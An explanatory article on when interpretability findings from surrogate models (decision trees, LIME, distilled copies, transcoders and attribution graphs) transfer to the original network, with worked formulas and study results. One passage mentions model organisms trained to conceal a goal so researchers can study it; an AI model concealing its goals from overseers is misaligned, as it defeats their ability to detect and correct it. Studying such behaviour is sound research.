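# When findings on surrogate or replacement models transfer to the original network

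## What a surrogate is and what it means for a finding to transfer

In neural network research, a surrogate is any model that researchers study in place of the network they want to understand, called the original network. A finding about the surrogate transfers when it is also true of the original network.

Researchers use a surrogate when the original model is too large or too tangled to follow step by step, or when it is closed. With many widely used language models, outsiders can only send and receive text and, at best, see the probabilities of a few likely next words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes large laboratories studying their own models in private while academic groups study small open models and hope that their findings generalise. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the surrogate and on the claim.

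### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes on the result. The numbers that flow through the network on a particular input are its activations, and a neuron is a unit within a layer that holds one of them. The transformations depend on the network's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed.

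Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Attention layers move information between positions, so the numbers at the end of a sentence can depend on a name at its beginning. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. They multiply the numbers at a position by a table of weights to get the activity of many neurons, apply a simple nonlinear rule such as setting negative values to zero, and multiply the result by a second table to produce their output.

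Neither kind of layer overwrites what came before it. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. For one attention layer followed by one MLP layer:

stream afterwards = stream before + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer adds to the stream, researchers can, to a good approximation, break it down into the contributions of individual parts.

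Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore tend to work with features. A feature is a direction (a particular pattern of activity across many neurons) or unit in a network's activations that stands for something recognisable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the connections by which they produce a behaviour.

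For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Using a more readable stand-in for the model, they traced a circuit in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer Austin.

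That circuit was a finding about the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, and the main finding transferred. One standard test is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's activity, or fix it at some value, and see what changes. The team used a forceful version, pushing the Dallas features below zero. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Another test is steering, in which researchers push activity along a chosen feature to change behaviour in a predicted way. When the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

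### Four kinds of surrogate

Surrogates differ in how they are connected to the original. An imitator is a model trained to reproduce the original's outputs on a set of inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats the original as a "teacher" and the imitator as a model simple enough for a person to reason with directly, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few inputs. A distilled copy, which is a smaller neural network trained on a larger one's outputs, is also an imitator, but it is much harder to interpret. Training an imitator this way requires no access to the original's internals, so it doesn't reward the imitator for following the original's intermediate steps.

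Replacement models are more closely tied to the original because researchers fit them to its layers. The Dallas example used a model of this type. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one by swapping the original's MLP layers for transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active layers trained to predict the MLP layers' outputs. The attention layers are left unchanged, so the replacement model shares some components with the original. Building one requires full access to the original's activations.

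A relative is a network trained separately for other purposes, not fitted to the original. Chlenski and colleagues, for example, asked how well open Llama and Qwen models can stand in for closed GPT and Gemini models. Even without fitting, similar designs, data and tasks may lead to similar networks, an idea researchers call universality.

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies or mice to learn about other animals. In AI research it means a model that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour, such as concealing a goal, so that they can study that behaviour. They may start with the original network or a similar one. If they start with the original, the two networks share most of their structure but differ in the behaviour under study, which the researchers added. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a network that has picked up the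 behaviour in ordinary training, or one that might do so in future.

These categories can overlap. An open relative also becomes an imitator if a team trains it further on a closed model's answers.

### Fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, which is how often or how closely its outputs match the original's on a given set of inputs. For a network that sorts loan applications, fidelity might be the share of applications on which surrogate and original give the same decision. Fidelity of 99% on one set of inputs implies little about fidelity on a very different set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* contrasts this empirical fidelity with functional equivalence, a stricter requirement that surrogate and original agree on every input in the domain of interest. How hard equivalence is to enforce depends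 strongly on the types of model involved.

A surrogate with high average fidelity can also miss behavior that matters. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Some surrogates matched their network closely, but the small part they missed was the network's extra accuracy over simpler models, which was in effect the reason for using a network at all. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

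Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may reach its outputs by different intermediate steps than the original. A surrogate that uses the same steps has mechanistic faithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) introduces the concern with the fact from computer science that many different algorithms can achieve the same effect.

Suppose two programs multiply whole numbers. One uses repeated addition. To find 23 × 47, it starts at zero and adds 23 forty-seven times. The other uses long multiplication. It looks up single-digit products in a stored times table to work out 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 40 = 920, then adds these to get 1,081. Both programs are correct for all whole numbers, so each has perfect fidelity to the other on every input, but neither is mechanistically faithful to the other because they reach the answer by different steps.

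The difference appears when a researcher alters the programs. Suppose she changes one entry in the times table, so that 3 × 7 gives 22 instead of 21. The long-multiplication program now answers 1,082 for 23 × 47, instead of 1,081. She can't make a corresponding change in the repeated-addition program, because it has no times table. A researcher who had studied only repeated addition would also wrongly predict that the long-multiplication program needs a hundred times as many steps to multiply 23 by 4,700 as by 47.

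For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to their replacement model so that all its activations and outputs exactly match those of the original network. They warn that the two models may still work by different mechanisms, and they measure mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing both and comparing their responses. Olah worries that a surrogate with different mechanisms may match the original on familiar inputs but behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

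Real networks sometimes compute in unexpected ways. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A program that carries the one would give the same answer, but it would be a poor guide to what happens inside the network.

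The word "faithful" has another use in this literature. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if researchers can ablate everything outside it without changing the network's performance on the task. This standard tests whether part of the original network is enough to account for a behaviour, whereas mechanistic faithfulness compares two different models.

### What might transfer

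A researcher studying a surrogate may want to draw any of four kinds of conclusions about the original network: what it will output, what it represents, which steps it uses to compute its output, or which mechanisms it lacks. Each kind requires more evidence than the one before it.

Claims about outputs are the easiest to support, because fidelity directly measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's. The test inputs do have to resemble the ones on which the prediction will be used. The two multiplication programs match completely by this measure.

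A claim about what the original network represents needs evidence from inside it, since a network can produce a correct answer without the concepts that a person would use. Claude 3.5 Haiku could in principle have given the same answer, "Austin", by memorising an association between Dallas and Austin, with no representation of Texas at all. Lindsey and colleagues considered this possibility and concluded that the model uses both the two-step route through Texas and a more direct shortcut.

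Claims about steps require still more evidence, because two systems can hold the same intermediate results and use them differently. Both multiplication programs produce the number 161, but it is a partial product in long multiplication and the running total after seven additions in repeated addition. Someone who found 161 in both programs might wrongly conclude that they work alike. To support a claim about steps, researchers need to show that one intermediate result drives the next in the original as it does in the surrogate, which generally requires intervening. Olah similarly distinguishes modelling a network's representations from modelling its computation. He thinks a set of features that describes the activations in an understandable way is useful even if the computation remains obscure, whereas a model of the computation can be actively misleading.

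Chlenski and colleagues compared models on a measure that falls between outputs and steps. They deleted one sentence at a time from the prompts of a yes-or-no reading test and recorded how much each deletion shifted a model's leaning between the two answers. Across pairs of models, one model's leanings typically accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deletions on one model accounted for only about 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed on which sentences supported it. Part of this gap arises because models that answer correctly will agree on which questions have yes as the answer, and the gap largely closes when the comparison covers only questions with the same correct answer. Even so, 45% leaves considerable room for error in an explanation carried over from one model to another.

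The claim that the original lacks some mechanism is the hardest to support. One confirmed instance is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but inferring that it is absent requires assuming that the surrogate has left out nothing relevant. A researcher who found no times table in the repeated-addition program, for example, could not infer that the long-multiplication program has none.

### Four views

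Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence a surrogate can provide by itself. Some hold that a surrogate's account of the original is good enough if the surrogate reliably predicts what the original will do. Others trust replacing one layer at a time, because a surrogate that must match the original at every layer has little room to compute differently. Others hold that one network can stand in for another, because networks with similar training tend to develop similar features and circuits. Still others argue that researchers should study the original directly wherever possible, since every surrogate adds a source of error unrelated to that network.

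## The view that good prediction is enough

People who study a network often want to know what it will do. A bank may want to know which applicants its network will reject, and a hospital may want to know which diagnoses its network will miss. On the first of the four views, a surrogate gives these users what they need if it predicts the original's outputs well on the inputs that matter. They can also measure the surrogate's fidelity without examining the original's internals.

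Engineers have long used surrogates that imitate the input-output behaviour of a complex physical system, which spares them costly runs of the system itself. *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (Li, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) points to this practice and to cognitive science, where models of memory or attention account for what people do without describing the brain's circuitry. Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the predictions of families of neural networks. From those predictions alone, the model recovered a known tendency of one common type of network to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones.

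Another argument for the view rests on how a network's knowledge is defined. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that people tend to identify this knowledge with the network's weights. They proposed defining it more abstractly, as a "learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". By that definition, two networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs have the same knowledge, even if their intermediate steps differ.

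### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and reaches a decision at the end of a branch. Standard methods learn the tree from a fixed set of examples, so after several splits, few examples are left on each branch to help choose the next test. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this shortage by querying a trained network, which can label any number of new inputs.

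Their algorithm, TREPAN, starts by replacing the labels in the training data with the network's own answers. To choose a question deep in the tree, it generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on that branch, has the network classify them, and picks the question that best separates the classes. It considers at least 1,000 inputs for each choice. TREPAN also decides where to extend the tree next, by giving each branch end n a score:

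f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at that branch end, and fidelity is measured only on those inputs. A branch end that receives 20% of inputs at 90% fidelity scores 0.02. One that receives 5% at 50% fidelity scores 0.025, so TREPAN would extend it first.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees they extracted from neural networks to 15 questions and tested them on four tasks. The trees matched the networks on 95.9% of test cases for congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. They were more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. On heart disease, the extracted tree was right in 81.8% of cases, compared with 71.0% for the standard tree and 84.5% for the network. The networks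 were tiny by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units. On promoters, the tree and the network still disagreed on one case in seven.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives the method a stronger statistical basis. It presents a successor, TREPAC, which uses learning theory to estimate how many examples and queries a tree needs, and applies it to language models of the BERT family. Guarantees of this kind hold with high probability, and only for inputs drawn in the same way as the queries.

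### Fitting one neighbourhood at a time

A short decision tree is unlikely to match a large modern network on every input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used a surrogate that is accurate only near the input a user wants explained. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of that input, for example by deleting random words from a text. It records the original model's output for each copy and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum over a few words, to the results. The weights show which words raised or lowered the output.

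LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises the sum of two terms:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The original is f, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice caps the number of words. L measures how badly g mimics f near the input x:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the input grows, and σ sets how quickly. Suppose one copy is close to the input and has weight 0.9, while another has lost most of its words and has weight 0.1. An error of 0.1 on the close copy adds 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 to the loss. An error three times as large on the distant copy adds the same amount, 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009.

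Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses by applying it to simple classifiers for which they already knew those words, at most ten per review. LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow, so the explanations exposed the fault even though each came from a surrogate valid for only one photograph.

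LIME can fail where the original model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, because no weighted sum fits its behaviour there. Ribeiro and colleagues note that users can detect this from the fitting error on the altered copies. Newer methods extend the idea to models that produce text or images, which have no single probability to fit. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) fits the surrogate to the distance between the original prompt's output and each altered prompt's output.

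### Copying a network into a smaller one

Hinton and colleagues used distillation to train copies that needed less computation to run. They were not studying interpretability, but their results show how much information a network's outputs can carry. An image classifier gives some probability to every category. For a photograph of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. These ratios show which categories the network treats as similar, information that is missing from the label "BMW" alone.

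The difficulty is that such tiny numbers barely affect training. Distillation enlarges them with a temperature T, which divides the network's raw scores z before they become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If the raw scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0, the usual temperature of 1 gives about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. A temperature of 5 gives about 70%, 21% and 9%. The small network then trains on a weighted average of two losses:

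loss = α × T² × H(large network's probabilities, small network's probabilities) + (1 − α) × H(correct label, small network's probabilities)

H is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving low probability to outcomes that are likely under the target. The first term uses the high temperature for both networks, and the second uses a temperature of 1. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance, because a higher temperature shrinks the first term's influence on the weights. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels.

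On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's outputs, it made 74. In another test, the team removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. After the team corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The team chose the size of that correction using the test images, which inflates the figure somewhat. Even so, the small network had learned a good deal about a kind of input that was missing from its training images.

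### Measures of agreement

"Good prediction" can mean several things, and a surrogate may do well on one measure and badly on another. The simplest measure, which Craven and Shavlik used, is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original network give the same answer. For language models, researchers often report top-1 agreement, the share of positions in a text at which both models rank the same next token first. Neither measure reflects how confident the models are.

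KL divergence does. It compares the original's probabilities p with the surrogate's probabilities q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i))

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the surrogate gives too little probability to outcomes that the original considers likely. Suppose the original gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the surrogate gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both prefer the first answer, so top-1 agreement is perfect. The KL divergence is

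0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

in units called nats, which go with the natural logarithm. In practical terms, if the original picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, it will give the second answer about 400 times in 1,000, while the surrogate predicts 100. Distillation works directly on this gap, because cross-entropy with the original's probabilities equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that the surrogate cannot change.

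Loss recovered applies when researchers replace part of a network and want to know how much performance survives. A language model's loss is its average penalty for failing to predict real text. The measure compares the loss with the substitute in place to the loss with that part removed altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with part removed − loss with substitute) / (loss with part removed − original loss)

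Suppose the original network's loss is 2.0, removing a part raises it to 6.0, and a substitute for that part brings it down to 2.2. The substitute recovers 3.8 of the 4.0 increase, or 95%. This score tends to be high even for a poor substitute when removing the part does severe damage, because almost any substitute improves on the damaged network. The score also measures how well the network predicts text, so a network with a substitute part could match the original's loss while making different mistakes.

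These measures are usually averages, and the cases that matter may be rare. People often turn to explanations to find out why a model failed, so *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting rules from networks, reports fidelity separately on inputs the network gets wrong.

### Explaining closed models through cheaper ones

These methods need only inputs and outputs, so they suit models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. In *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) built surrogates for three networks that read hospital discharge notes and assign standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. For each code, a surrogate computed a weighted sum over the words in the note. They trained the surrogates on the networks' predicted probabilities, not on the correct codes, and note that the same approach would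 work for a proprietary model given a collection of its predictions.

How well the surrogates did depends heavily on the measure. The surrogate for one network, DR-CAML, scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of how reliably it ranks notes that the network gave a code above notes that the network did not. It scored much lower on F1, which measures how well the surrogate's codes match the network's once a cut-off turns probabilities into decisions. Its F1 was 0.42 when all decisions were pooled and 0.05 when every code counted equally, however rare. This surrogate might be good enough for a hospital that wants a ranked list of notes to review, but it is not good enough for one that wants to reproduce the network's decisions.

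The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that people cannot trust an explanation without knowing that it is faithful. Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply that users can judge from these fidelity measurements whether a surrogate is faithful enough for their purpose. They add that before relying on the surrogate for a high-stakes prediction, users can check whether it agrees with the original model on that case.

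Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, turned a check of this kind into a procedure for large language models. One LIME explanation can take 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100. To reduce this cost, they run LIME, or a similar method called Kernel SHAP, on a cheap open model and use the result to explain the expensive one. The result, a weighted sum, is a surrogate for the cheap model, which is itself a surrogate for GPT-4o. Fidelity here means how often the weighted sum predicts the expensive model's answers on altered versions of the input.

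For each task, the procedure samples up to 50 inputs on which the two models agree and tests, at 99% confidence, whether the cheap model's explanations achieve at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made directly from the expensive model. Then, for each new input, it checks whether both models give the same answer. If they don't, the user pays for a direct explanation.

Liu and colleagues tried this with 12 models on sentence sentiment, multiple-choice exam questions and short factual questions. Explanations from two mid-sized Qwen models reached over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own, and the procedure cut costs by up to 88%. The screen is designed to reject anything below 90%, which partly explains why the models that pass score above that level. The more informative result is that every expensive model had at least one cheap stand-in that passed. The team also planted misleading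 examples in GPT-4o's prompts and used the cheap explanations to find and delete them. GPT-4o's accuracy on sentiment recovered to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using its own explanations and 87.1% with random deletion.

The screen matters because explanations from a poor stand-in can fail badly on the original model. On the sentiment task, LIME explanations from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights predicted 89% of GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs. Explanations from a version with half a billion weights predicted 99% of that small model's own answers but only 26% of GPT-4o's, which is worse than guessing at random between "positive" and "negative".

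Chlenski and colleagues, who found that open and closed models agreed more on answers than on the sentences behind them, were more cautious. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the effects on one model typically accounted for only 17% of the variation in the effects on another. They compared the size of each deletion's effect, whereas Liu and colleagues counted correctly predicted answers, which are easier to predict when most alterations leave the answer unchanged. Chlenski and colleagues recommend using agreement on predictions as a first screen, then testing whatever the explanation is about.

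They also found that a stand-in's reliability varies from prompt to prompt. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, a Qwen model identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the remaining prompts, its success rate was 47%. Selecting the prompts where the stand-in was most confident did not improve the rate.

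### What the view claims about mechanism

In its modest form, the view makes no claim about mechanism. A tree extracted by TREPAN describes which inputs lead to which decisions, but the network may not reach those decisions through the tree's sequence of questions. LIME goes slightly further by predicting how the original network's output would change if someone removed a word from the input. This is a causal claim about the input rather than the mechanism, and anyone who can query the original network can test it.

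For one patient's note, Wood-Doughty and colleagues' surrogate and DR-CAML both highlighted almost the same passage, about a mucus plug, as the reason for a code. The team suggested that the surrogate appeared faithful in how it made its prediction as well as in what it predicted. But DR-CAML recalculates each word's importance for every note, while the surrogate gives a word the same weight wherever it appears. The match supports a claim about which words mattered, but not about the steps that led from those words to the code.

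The view also depends on knowing in advance which inputs matter. A surrogate that agrees with the original on one set of inputs can still be built to mislead, and a distilled copy that agrees there can diverge on other inputs. A bank that wants to forecast decisions on applicants much like last year's may find this risk acceptable. But even a surrogate with perfect fidelity does not show an engineer which of the original's weights to change to remove a fault.

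## The view that replacing one layer at a time preserves the mechanism

To find such a fault, an engineer needs a surrogate that follows the original's intermediate steps. Some researchers try to build one by making it reproduce the original's state after every layer as well as the final output, which leaves the surrogate few ways to compute that output differently.

Olah illustrates the argument with sorting programs. Many programs can sort a list, but far fewer also match another program's memory after each step. Given the list 4, 3, 1, 2, one program repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into place, so its memory holds 1, 3, 4, 2 after one pass and 1, 2, 4, 3 after two. Another takes each number in turn and inserts it where it belongs among those to its left, so its memory holds 3, 4, 1, 2 after one pass and 1, 3, 4, 2 after two. Both finish with 1, 2, 3, 4 after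 three passes, but their memory already differs after the first.

This comparison can't detect differences within a pass. The first program could search for the smallest number from the left or from the right, and its memory afterwards would be the same. A layer of a neural network may involve thousands of neurons, so a surrogate that matches the layer's output can still compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues hope that fitting their replacement model to every layer, on a broad range of text, makes a different mechanism less likely, but they don't regard this as a guarantee.

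### How a transcoder imitates a layer

Before transcoders, researchers mostly looked for features with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations at one point in a model from a small number of active features. Sparse autoencoders can show which features are present before and after an MLP layer, but not how the layer turned one set into the other. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, so it also models the computation.

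Others had proposed transcoders earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave them their first thorough test. Their transcoder works in three steps. An encoder compares the layer's input with a stored pattern for each feature and produces a score. The transcoder then sets negative scores to zero, which leaves most features inactive. Finally, a decoder adds up one output pattern for each active feature, scaled by how active that feature is:

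z = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec × z + b_dec

Here x is the layer's input and z lists the feature activations. W_enc and W_dec are tables of the encoder and decoder patterns, b_enc and b_dec are fixed offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. z usually has far more entries than x.

Training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs plus a penalty for activity:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × Σ z(i)

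The constant λ sets how much accuracy the transcoder gives up for sparsity. Suppose activating one more feature at a strength of 2 would reduce the squared error from 0.50 to 0.46. If λ is 0.05, the penalty rises by 0.10 while the error falls by only 0.04, so training will tend to leave the feature off. A researcher then has fewer features to read, but the transcoder copies the layer slightly less accurately.

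Transcoders also make it easy to calculate how one feature affects another in a later layer. When the effect passes directly through the residual stream, it is

effect of i on j = z(i) × (decoder pattern of i · encoder pattern of j)

The dot stands for a sum of products that measures how well the two patterns line up. Only z(i) depends on the prompt. The other factor stays fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection between the features on every input. Dunefsky and colleagues contrast this with sparse autoencoders, where a test on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same. Fixed connections can also show which words activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the word pieces with the strongest connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that it responds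 mainly to Polish surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights. They found that the transcoders were at least as sparse as sparse autoencoders and damaged the model's predictions no more. In a blind comparison on Pythia, a model with 410 million weights, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. The samples are too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but the results don't suggest that modelling the computation makes features harder to interpret.

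A year later, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output:

f(x) = W₂ × TopK(W₁ × x + b₁) + W_skip × x + b₂

TopK keeps only a chosen number of the largest activations, which removes the need for a sparsity penalty. The new term, W_skip × x, handles the part of the layer's computation that a single weight matrix can do, leaving the rest to the features. In one comparison on a small Pythia model, replacing an MLP layer with a plain transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, while a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. Automated scores for how well a short description predicts a feature's activity were also slightly higher with the skip path. But Paulo and colleagues do not interpret the skip path itself, so part of the better fit comes from a component that remains unexplained.

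### From one layer to the whole network

Replacing one layer is a very different test from replacing all of them. In a full replacement model, each transcoder receives states that other transcoders helped to produce. These differ somewhat from the states it was trained on, and small errors can grow from layer to layer.

Ameisen and colleagues built their replacement model from a cross-layer transcoder. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to it:

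predicted output of layer ℓ = Σ W_dec(k → ℓ) × a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W_dec(k → ℓ) holds the patterns they write to layer ℓ. The training loss sums the squared errors over all layers, so the transcoder is still trained to match each MLP output.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the chains of features researchers have to follow, because each feature can write to several layers. Networks often repeat or strengthen the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. The merged version is easier to read, but its causal structure differs from the original network's. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes a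 mismatch in mechanism more likely.

Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out uninteresting tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, a surrogate that disagrees with the original on half of the less obvious cases can't stand in for it without some correction.

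### Making the surrogate exact on one prompt

To supply that correction, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors that the network uses to keep its activations in range. Then, at each layer and position, they add an error term to the transcoder's output:

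error = original MLP output − transcoder output

Adding these error terms would make any surrogate match the original exactly on that prompt. Suppose the original layer squares its input and the surrogate doubles it. For an input of 3, the original gives 9 and the surrogate gives 6, so the error term is 3 and the corrected surrogate also gives 9. If the input rises to 4, the original gives 16, but the corrected surrogate gives 8 + 3 = 11. Even a surrogate that always outputs zero would match on the first input, with an error term of 9. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a curve at one point and departs from it further away.

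What the error terms do provide is complete accounting. With attention and scaling fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up, and whatever the transcoder missed appears as a separate contribution. Researchers can draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. The arrow from one feature to another has the strength

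A = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

and the arrows into a feature add up to the total input that determines whether it becomes active.

For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these feed features for writing "DAG". The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the team prunes it. The default pruning keeps about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group similar features by hand, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

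A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the original network, and researchers can test it by changing the same features there. It can also leave out the important part of a computation. The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked option B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another case, Claude refused a request for malicious code written in scrambled text. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

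Dunefsky and colleagues had also hoped for more than tracing one prompt at a time, since fixed connections between features should describe the network on every input. With millions of features, many of these connections are accidental. When Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of features against about 150 million tokens of text, a significant share of even the strongest positive connections linked features that were never active together. Such connections probably have no effect on what the network does. Ameisen and colleagues also found the fixed connections hard to interpret unless they narrowed the domain, for example to two-digit addition.

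### Measuring the match inside the network

Since error terms make any surrogate exact on one prompt, researchers need to know how much work those terms are doing. For a single layer, a common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the original layer's output, ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, and ȳ is that layer's average output. The sums run over many inputs. A perfect copy scores 0, and a transcoder that always predicts the average scores 1. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of this general kind, averaged across layers, of about 11.5% for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

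An average error doesn't show whether the missing part matters for a particular answer, so the team also uses two scores calculated from the attribution graph. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input tokens without passing through an error term.

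Suppose a graph is a chain in which the output depends on one feature, that feature on a second, and the second on an input token. At each of the three links, an error term supplies 20% of the influence. Completeness is 80%, because 80% of the input to each node comes from a feature or token. The replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, because it counts only paths that avoid error terms at every link.

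This difference helps explain the appeal of cross-layer transcoders. On a prompt about contacting a patent examiner by telephone, the graphs from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.78 and 0.80, but their replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61. Shorter paths have fewer places for an error to enter. Both scores describe the surrogate's graph, so a high score would not rule out that the original model computes the same layer outputs in another way.

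### Image generators

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the approach to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Its early blocks process the text prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in 16 of these blocks, and gave each the current step as an input. After training, the transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained in the image stream and 0.1% to 1.1% in the text stream.

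They then replaced all 32 MLP layers together, without error terms, and generated pictures from 512 prompts. They compared the results in the compressed form the model produces before converting them into pixels. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 0.784. The pictures kept the overall composition and object placement but differed in textures and small details. This test left the attention layers and 41 other blocks untouched, so its results describe a partly replaced network. When they added error terms and fixed attention at a single step, similarity ranged from 0.985 to 1.000 depending on the step, and rounding caused the remaining gap.

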